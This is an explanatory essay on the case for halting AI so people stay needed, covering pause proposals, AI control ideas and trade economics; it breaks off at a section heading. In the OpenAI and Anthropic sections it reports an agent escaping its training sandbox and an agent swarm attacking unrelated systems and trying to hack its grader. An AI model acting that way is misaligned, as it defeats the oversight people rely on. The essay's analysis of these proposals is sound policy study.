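# Halting AI development so that people remain useful to AI

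## The argument and what it assumes

Some researchers and campaigners want to halt further growth in the capability of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, for a time or for good. Most of them argue that nobody yet knows how to keep much stronger systems under control. A less familiar argument for a halt is that further progress could end the need for people. AI systems still rely on people to make their chips and keep the power on, and the firms and governments that use AI still rely on workers and taxpayers. If that reliance keeps people safe, or at least obliges others to take notice of them, then progress that ends it is dangerous even when every machine works as intended.

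Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Those with power over people treat them well only while people supply something they need.
2. More capable AI will supply the same thing better and more cheaply.
3. No other protection will be reliable in time, whether that means AI that cares about people or laws that bind AI and its owners.
4. A halt at the right point would keep people needed.

The conclusion is that governments should halt AI capability at that point.

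The word "only" makes being needed a necessary condition of good treatment but not a sufficient one, since a slave owner needs slaves and still mistreats them. The premises therefore support the claim that people cannot safely do without a halt. Concluding that people would fare well after a halt requires the further claim that being needed usually brings decent treatment.

Premise 1 is also too strong if taken literally, since parents feed infants and states pay pensions to people who will never work again. A defender could answer that infants grow up to work and pensioners vote, but it seems wiser to make a weaker claim, that need is the only protection left when the stronger party has no goodwill. The argument then depends mostly on premise 3, because it fails if goodwill or law is enough to protect people.

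Philosophers say that something has instrumental value to an agent when it is a means to the agent's other ends, and intrinsic value when the agent wants it for its own sake. Horses have had both kinds of value. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the horses that remained after cars arrived into a small number that were still useful and others whose owners loved them. Premise 1 bases human safety on people's instrumental value to AI, and premise 3 is that we should not count on AI valuing people intrinsically.

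The argument does not imply that a person's worth lies in being useful. In *You can just say it*, the blogger noperator objects to defences of human work that treat people as valuable because their output is good, since the human lead over AI is narrowing. A supporter of the halt argument can agree entirely, because its premises concern what AI systems and institutions will in fact value. Someone may hold human life precious while doubting that an AI system will.

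### Who needs people

In the direct version of the argument, the AI systems themselves need people. An AI system that has its own goals and could harm people still has a reason to leave alone the technician who replaces failed drives in the data centre it runs on, but only until a robot can do the job. *Help Them*, on the website Island Problem, gives a hopeful version of the same idea: people might help such systems with their goals, offering creativity, intuition or cultural knowledge, so that the systems might keep them around. This proposal doesn't involve halting AI development.

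In the institutional version, states and firms need people, and stop needing them once AI does the work. A phone company listens to its call-centre staff partly because a strike would leave customers on hold. If an AI system answers the calls, a strike no longer has that effect, and the staff lose their leverage even if the system has no goals of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole societies. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because economies and states have always depended on human labour and thought, and break down if they neglect the people who provide them. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In their example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits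 has little incentive to give its citizens representation.

In the direct version of the argument, people mainly stand to lose their lives. In the institutional version, they may at first lose only influence, while their incomes hold up or even rise, although Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse scenario in which people cannot afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

Both versions leave open how many people an AI system would need. A system that depends on a hundred thousand technicians has a reason to protect them, but that reason doesn't obviously extend to the other eight billion people. Premise 1 covers "people" in general only if the system needs a broad range of people, or if it must keep the rest of the population content in order to get the few it needs.

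### How it differs from the usual case for a pause

*Stop AI*, an essay posted in April 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, is typical of the more common argument for halting AI. It divides plans into those for staying in control of AI as it becomes superhuman and those for stopping AI from becoming that powerful. It argues that some plans for staying in control might work, but none is good enough to count on, so the world should stop AI through an indefinite global pause. *Pausing AI is progress* adds that a pause would give developers time to build the technology properly, without the market pressure of a race.

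This reasoning does not depend on people being useful. *Stop AI* briefly mentions the institutional version of the argument when it lists risks that would justify a stop even without any danger of extinction. One is that everyone could lose their jobs and perhaps, as a result, their means of subsistence. But the paper does not argue that people's safety depends on being needed, or look for a level of AI capability at which they would still be needed.

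The same gap appears in a more systematic treatment. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), set out what they regard as the four main ways humanity could survive AI:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy people;
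- people can reliably detect and disable any system that does want to destroy them.

Their list does not include people's continued usefulness to AI. They say a ban requires decision-makers to become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then coordinate. They think accidents are among the more likely ways to reach that point. One of their scenarios somewhat resembles the institutional version, since in it the powerful ban further development because stronger AI might upset an order that favours them. But those rulers act to protect their own authority, without considering whether everyone else remains useful.

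Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. If researchers solved it so completely that every system did exactly what its owner intended, the main ground for the pause in *Stop AI* would disappear. The direct version would also lose most of its force, because systems that want what people want do not need a selfish reason to spare them. The institutional version would be unaffected, because an AI system that obeys the phone company perfectly would replace the call-centre staff as thoroughly as a disobedient one, and probably sooner. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that institutions can drift away from human interests while each AI system in them follows its local instructions, so aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. Alignment would answer the institutional version too if the term were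 stretched to mean that AI serves everybody's interests, not just its owner's, but that would turn a technical problem into a political one about who gets to instruct the systems.

The argument from control and the argument from usefulness support different kinds of halt. A pause meant to keep AI under control can end once someone shows how to control the next generation of systems, while a halt meant to keep people useful must last until some other protection replaces it. The two halts may also need to begin at different points. A system can be easy to control and still cheap enough to displace most office workers, in which case a halt meant to keep those workers needed would have to come earlier than one meant to keep AI under control.

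The direct version is also odd because it does not assume that people remain in control indefinitely. A commenter on *Stop AI* remarked that both of its kinds of plan make this assumption, but that some plans do not. The direct version relies on an AI system's need for people, so it requires no control over the system after the halt, only that the system can work out where its own interests lie.

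### Where the idea comes from

Every part of this argument was in print by 1863. That year the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. It describes machines as a new kingdom of life that will in time rule the earth. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He also expected the machines to be kind, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals." People would feed them, mend them and above all reproduce them. He allowed that this dependence might end if machines acquired reproductive organs of their own, noted that people had every incentive to help them do so, and then called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

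Butler stated both parts of the argument, and the halt he wanted was more drastic than any modern one, but he did not connect the two. He called for war on the machines because of their coming supremacy and the servitude of the people who tend them. He expected the machines to treat people well, like domestic animals, but he did not consider that a good future and wanted the machines destroyed anyway. He therefore saw being needed as part of the problem.

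An early source for the institutional version is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired essay by the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quotes it at length from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski supposed that machines come to do everything better than people and that a small elite keeps control of them. Human work is then unnecessary and "the masses will be superfluous, a useless burden on the system". He wrote that a ruthless elite might kill them, a humane one might let their numbers fall through lower birth rates, and a soft-hearted one would keep them healthy and occupied but unfree, with the status of domestic animals.

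Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in this one passage. Joy himself was alarmed because robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology can copy themselves, which could let individuals cause mass destruction. The Register complained in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski extract and ignored Joy's actual thesis. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected competing robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought taxes on robot labour could delay this, "perhaps for a long while", which amounts to an early denial of premise 3.

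By 2012, the claim that AI would need people was used mainly as reassurance. Kaj Sotala, who was compiling a survey of proposed responses to AI risk, asked LessWrong readers where they had seen it argued that AI is no great danger because it will always need something humans have. His survey had a category for the claim, but he had only two sources for it, one of them Butler's letter. He wanted sources arguing that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose something irreplaceable, not more about the gains from trade, for which he had enough citations. Readers offered half-remembered conversations, a remark from an interview, some science fiction and a few arguments of their own. Several questioned the inference, asking whether a machine that needed people would necessarily refrain from killing them and pointing out that people could be needed without having good lives. The argument for a halt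 is a conditional version of this reassurance. It holds that AI may be safe for people if it needs them, so AI development should stop while it still does.

### Who holds which premise

Nobody appears to have defended all four premises together. Several authors hold some of them, and what they recommend varies a good deal.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives the closest modern statement of premises 1 to 3 in the direct version. It argues that people could survive superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, only if they stayed useful to the AI or the AI cared about them. They could not stay useful, because the AI could find more efficient uses for the matter and energy they consume. It would also be unlikely to care about them even slightly if developers raced to build it. The passage does not include premise 4, since it dismisses the hope that people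 would stay useful and does not mention a halt that would preserve their usefulness.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein accept a version of premise 1 and doubt premise 2. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that both sides have more to gain from trade than from conflict. They concede that the scheme fails if people have nothing to offer. AI could buy resources from people for a while, but once it owned them, peace would depend on the value of human labour. They expect AI to become more efficient than people at every task it values, but argue that people might still be worth hiring because of comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other goods than the AI would to produce something. This depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, which people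 do not need to live, it gains by leaving some work to them. If it is short of energy, which people do need, it has a motive to seize the power supply and let them starve.

Their remedy is to give AI systems rights. The closest they come to limiting capability is opposing a right for AI systems to improve themselves, because a sudden jump in an AI's power would make earlier promises between people and AI systems hard to believe. Goldstein is also an author of the survival taxonomy, which suggests that treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights could help bring about the alignment story. The taxonomy treats trade as a tool for this and doesn't include a separate survival story based on it.

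Kulveit and colleagues accept the institutional version of premises 1 and 2, and much of premise 3, since they know of no concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their proposals still stop short of a halt. They suggest better measures of human influence, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to fund human participation in key sectors, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. A halt would sacrifice a great deal of value. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A defender of premise 4 would challenge that assumption by proposing to interrupt the progress.

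The full argument has no advocates, perhaps because those who expect that people will soon stop being useful to AI also tend to expect AI to escape human control, which is a more direct reason to stop. Those who expect humans to remain worth trading with have less reason to want a halt.

Different kinds of evidence bear on the four premises. For premise 1, the evidence comes from the history of groups whose work lost its value and from formal models of conflict. The models matter most for the direct version, because no AI system has yet held that sort of power over people. For premise 2, it comes from economic models of trade and wages, and from measurements of what AI can do at work without human help. Premise 3 depends on philosophical arguments about why an advanced AI might want people around, and on the progress of alignment research and law. Assessing premise 4 requires the details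 of actual proposals, since each would stop something different. It also requires the same workplace measurements, because a halt cannot preserve a need for people that has already gone.

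## Proposals to stop or limit AI capability, and the reasons they give

Campaigners and researchers have proposed halting AI development or capping AI capability since 2023, and in 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic added their own plans for slowing down. Many of these people mention jobs or obsolescence, but that does not show that they want to keep people useful. The condition they set for resuming development is better evidence of their aim, and those who would resume once the systems are safe are trying to keep control of AI.

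### Calls for a pause or a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be voluntary and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

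The signatories gave their reasons as a series of questions, some of which come close to the argument from usefulness. They asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also asked about propaganda and about losing control of civilisation. The questions about work and replacement help to explain the signatories' alarm, but they had no bearing on when the pause would end. The laboratories were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit them, and a model that satisfied those protocols could still have automated every fulfilling job.

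No laboratory paused. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause had made little sense at the time because nobody could have said what to do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for safety research, but it has much less force against a halt meant to keep people useful, because such a halt needs no research programme.

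PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands later in 2023, called for an indefinite pause. It wants a treaty and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would allow developers to train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they can guarantee safety. The pause would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI counts job losses among the risks of AI, and democratic control is a wider condition than safety, but it would not ensure that people remain useful, because voters can control a technology that has made their labour worthless. GPT-4 is also several generations old. An agency that applied the rule today would block every new frontier model but leave existing models much stronger than GPT-4 on the market, doing the work they already do.

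The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, refers to human uselessness more plainly than any of the other mass petitions. The first concern about superintelligence in its preamble is "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", followed by losses of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security and possible extinction. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition.

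The statement lists obsolescence as one concern among several, and the signatories did not claim that people are safe only while somebody needs them. They may have been thinking of lost income or lost dignity. The condition of public support leaves room for the argument from usefulness, because voters could reject superintelligence on that ground even if every scientist were satisfied. But the stopping point comes too late for that argument. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms *all* humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a system that outperformed nine people in ten would still be legal, although those nine would already have lost most of their bargaining power.

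### A ban on AI that is autonomous, general and intelligent

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a lower limit in *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay from 2025. He would forbid systems that combine high degrees of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, gives examples of systems that are less worrying because they lack at least one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but has little capability or autonomy. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable at one thing. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre would allow them with a good deal of care. He calls the systems that remain "Tool AI".

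Since none of the three properties is easy to measure, Aguirre also proposes caps on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP in total and the running of a system at 10^20 FLOP per second. The training cap is about fifty times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It is doubtful that such caps would hold back capability for long, because developers keep learning to do more with less computation. To make the caps enforceable, Keep The Future Human recommends that companies operating in the United States register every training run above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. Chip makers would have to build controls into their hardware, with stricter ones for chips in clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second. International agreement would come later.

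Loss of control is still Aguirre's main reason, but replacement matters more to him than to most advocates of a halt. He contrasts tools with an "uncontrollable rival or replacement". He argues that AI beyond his proposed limit can directly replace people and groups of people, and would concentrate power in the companies or governments that own it, or in the AI systems themselves. He writes that nuclear physics does not need an AI physicist because we already have physicists, and that we should give them and the world's biologists and chemists better tools. He admits that cures for some diseases will arrive later under his proposal.

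Aguirre expects that under his ban far fewer jobs would disappear wholesale, but that AI would still displace a great deal of labour over a period of years. He thinks governments would therefore probably need some form of universal income or assets, and a cultural shift towards work that is hard to automate. He would let the ban end once developers can build the forbidden systems with a guarantee that they are safe and beneficial.

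His proposal would still do something to keep people useful. If AI systems may not be autonomous, somebody has to be employed to decide what they do, but an economy might not need many such people. A general and very capable system that only answers questions might let one accountant do the work of thirty, and the need for a human would not protect the jobs of the other twenty-nine.

### OpenAI's proposals

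The OpenAI statement that comes closest to defending a human role is *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published in June 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. They expected people's part in setting directions, making trade-offs and taking responsibility to become more important as AI improved. They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The Decoder noticed a change of tone from the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI had set itself the goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI now expected AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, alongside its own staff.

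This argument about human roles weighs against a halt, because nobody needs to stop progress to protect human judgement if progress makes that judgement more valuable. If Altman and Pachocki are wrong about that, their objection to automating everything would need some means of enforcement. They named no tasks they would reserve for people and no level of capability at which development should stop.

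In September the emphasis moved to control. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalled a night in 2023 when early results persuaded him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), a post on a campaigning blog, quotes his central warning that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Part of the trouble is that OpenAI relies on its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering, and these are becoming a less reliable guide to what the models are doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki's essay as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but also needs international coordination to make all developers keep to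 formal safety standards.

On the same day, OpenAI published figures about its own use of AI. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. The company added that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki's call for a slowdown is compatible with the company's pride in its agents if the aim is control, but the two would be very hard to reconcile if he wanted to keep people needed.

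On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment and leave people in control, and that this is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

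They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model reads a text of N words and gives each word, just before seeing it, the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely ones. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

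Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty in their proposal. They did propose basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated environment in which the company was training it, and that the pause had done real harm to the company's competitive position. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

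A requirement to prove safeguards would limit any laboratory that could not meet it, but a limit "relative to people" sounds more like a guarantee of human usefulness than it is. Altman and Brockman assume that superintelligence will exceed human ability and leave it to society to decide by how much. People may be able to monitor a system that is better than they are at every job, and this proposal would allow such a system if they could.

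### Anthropic's proposals

The word "pacing" entered the debate with an open letter in July 2026. Employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, counted over 1,000 signatures about a week after the letter was published, and a later report from the think tank IFP put the number at over 1,300. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive. They say there are many reasons to want this, and that their own is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

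Amodei took up the term in September, in the first of two essays. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could make AI advance faster than anyone could understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. The agents also sacrificed individual members for the success of the group and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

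His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its models, training processes and staff, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
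3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He listed serious economic disruption among the dangers of AI, but it was not one of the two things that had convinced him to slow down.

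Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The objection is stronger against a halt meant to keep people useful, because an AI company has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe but no commercial reason to keep its customers dependent on their employees.

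*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, the same day as the OpenAI proposal, moved from a general plan to an outline for legislation. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he was convinced that the industry had reached the most dangerous stage of AI development and had to slow down enough to steer it.

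He proposed five principles for the law. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) contains the fullest quotations and the most detailed response.

- *Risk assessment.* Companies would have to assess risks every time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
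- *Embedded evaluators.* The access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily would become compulsory for all frontier companies.
- *A speed limit on self-improvement.* For 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- *Pacing the frontier.* The government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

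Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he insisted that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agreed with both points. Mowshowitz was less persuaded by the underlying assumption that, as he described it, operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

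Anthropic adopted part of the scheme on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and a small first step. The company also delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No security incident prompted the delay, and he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks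 a speed limit*, more than 100 staff were also moving to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

Critics who favour a halt thought this far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation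 of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland acknowledges that the estimates are very uncertain, but Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got results of a similar size from the same model.

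Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and that Amodei is wrong to suppose domestic measures might be enough. His reasons all concern existential danger, so he and Amodei disagree here about how long it takes to learn to control AI. Neither proposes to stop AI from replacing people once it can be controlled.

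Amodei's speed limit is the one partial exception. He intends it to prevent a future in which models build their own successors "without any human intervention and understanding". During the waiting period a company must rely on its researchers and its older models, so AI research is the only occupation whose automation he would slow by law. He wants people in that job because they might notice something going wrong, and their continued employment is a side effect.

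### Limits on autonomy and built-in dependence

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, has suggested limiting what AI systems may do without permission, rather than limiting their capability. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he began with the problem behind the institutional version of the argument, which is that even if alignment succeeds and AI systems do basically what people intend, they will still outperform people at almost every job. They will also think faster and be easier to manage, so there will be strong economic pressure to let them run companies, and perhaps armies and governments.

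Schulman's remedy is a limit that the AI system enforces on itself, which he called a leash. Before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone, the system must get a person's approval. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the system might have to teach them the background first and even quiz them. Schulman thought developers could start on this straight away with existing alignment methods, because an assistant that asks before spending its owner's money or handing over a password is already useful against fraud.

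Schulman acknowledged two flaws in the leash. Everyone would be under pressure to drop it because it slows things down. He thought it was a more serious problem that, once regulators were involved, every occupation would lobby for rules that stop AI from doing its work. He gave the example of the New York subway, where trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. Schulman saw this as a drawback, but for someone who wants people to stay needed, the conductors are a modest success. They also show how artificial such a need can be, since a railway that must employ conductors by law has a reason to keep them only while the law lasts, and a strong reason to campaign against it.

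Requiring a human signature has the same weakness. An AI system with this requirement needs people only because somebody wrote it in, and the system's owner could remove it in the next version. The requirement also makes only the people with authority to sign necessary. For example, a system might need an executive to approve the dismissal of 400 clerks without needing the clerks themselves.

Data centres could also be designed to depend on human technicians. Operators could choose to do this, or governments could require it, by excluding maintenance robots and using equipment that only a person on site can service. The idea has not been worked out in detail. It is attractive because the protection described in the direct version of the argument would last however capable the AI system became. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could enforce the rule within a country. But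 the rule would also have to cover power stations and chip factories, and apply in every country where an AI system might move its work. It would also give the system a strong motive to acquire its own robots.

Aguirre's plan for hardware controls would create a different kind of dependence. Chips in the largest clusters would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing, so the AI system would depend on whoever issues that permission. This might be a good way to control the system, but it would give the system no reason to value anyone else.

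### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What would stop, and when | Who would enforce it | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) | Training of models stronger than GPT-4, for at least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | Safety and control, with questions about jobs and replacement |
| PauseAI (from 2023) | Training of general models stronger than GPT-4, until safe and under democratic control | An international agency under a treaty | Safety and control |
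| Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent; training above 10^27 FLOP; running above 10^20 FLOP per second | National governments, later an international agreement | Control, with replacement and concentrated power close behind |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Development of superintelligence, until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not named | A list that begins with economic obsolescence and ends with extinction |
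| Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) | Automation of everything; no threshold given | An international body able to slow development | Human fulfilment, safety and control |
| Letter from AI company staff (July 2026) | Nothing yet; asks for the means to pace automated AI development | The US government, with other countries | Managing the pace of automated AI development |
| Pachocki (September 2026) | Further scaling, where alignment and monitoring fall behind | OpenAI itself, then international coordination | Control |
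| Amodei (September and November 2026) | Use of a new model to improve the next one, for 60 to 90 days; models past certain thresholds without matching safeguards | The US government | Control and misuse |
| Anthropic's voluntary steps (November 2026) | The same use of new models, for 14 days; one training run, for at least six weeks | Anthropic | Security and alignment |
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Superintelligence beyond evolving limits relative to people; first limit not set | Not named | Human control and empowerment |
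| Lifland (December 2026) | AI research and development, as soon as possible | The US government, then an international agreement | Existential risk |
| Schulman, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* | Consequential actions without informed human approval | The AI system itself, perhaps with regulators | Human control of institutions that AI could otherwise run |
| Data centres that need human hands | Maintenance by robots; no limit on capability | Operators or government inspectors | Keeping AI dependent on people |

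## Economic models of trade between people and AI

An AI system that is better than people at everything, or a firm that owns one, could still gain by buying human work. This follows from the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo published in 1817. It is the main economic objection to premise 2 of the halt argument, that more capable AI will supply everything people supply, but better and more cheaply. If the objection succeeds, people will stay useful however far AI progresses, and nobody needs to halt AI to keep them useful. The theory shows that people would have something to sell, but not how much anyone would pay for it.

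### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 designs or 50 meals, and a person can make one design or two meals. The AI is far better at both jobs, but it gives up two designs for every meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, and the AI has one in designing.

Both sides gain if the person cooks and sells meals to the AI for between half a design and two designs each. At one design per meal, an hour of cooking earns the person two designs, twice as many as they could have made themselves in that hour. The AI gives up two designs for two meals, but would have made four fewer designs if it had cooked them itself. The same trades would still benefit both sides if the AI were a thousand times faster at both jobs, because each meal it cooked would still mean two fewer designs.

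To turn this into a wage, imagine a restaurant owner who can either hire the person or rent the AI. Let c be the value of an hour of AI time, and let h and a be the number of meals that the person and the AI can cook in an hour. The AI matches the person's hour of work in h/a hours, at a cost of c × h/a, and the owner has no reason to pay the person more than that. The hourly wage w therefore has a ceiling:

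w ≤ c × h/a

The AI needs 2/50 of an hour, or 2.4 minutes, to do the person's hour of cooking. If it could otherwise make 100 designs an hour that sell for $50 each, c is $5,000 and the wage ceiling is $200 an hour. If c is $1, the ceiling is 4 cents. Cooking is the right task for this calculation because it is the one people do best relative to the AI. For a person who designed for a living, the hourly ceiling would be $50 when c is $5,000 and one cent when c is $1.

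Progress in AI has opposing effects on the ceiling. If an AI system becomes twice as fast at both jobs and designs still sell for $50, it earns twice as much per hour, so c doubles, h/a halves and the ceiling stays at $200. The ceiling falls if AI improves faster at cooking than at designing, or if a larger supply of designs pushes down their price.

People could still afford food if their wages were capped at 4 cents an hour. AI time that cheap could produce a meal for 2 cents, so an hour's wage would buy two meals, as many as the person could have cooked at home in that hour. But a meal also takes land and energy. If the ingredients cost $3, then 4 cents an hour is far below subsistence, the income a person needs to stay alive. The dispute over comparative advantage is therefore partly about the value of AI time and partly about the price of resources that people and AI both use.

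### Whether AI time will stay expensive

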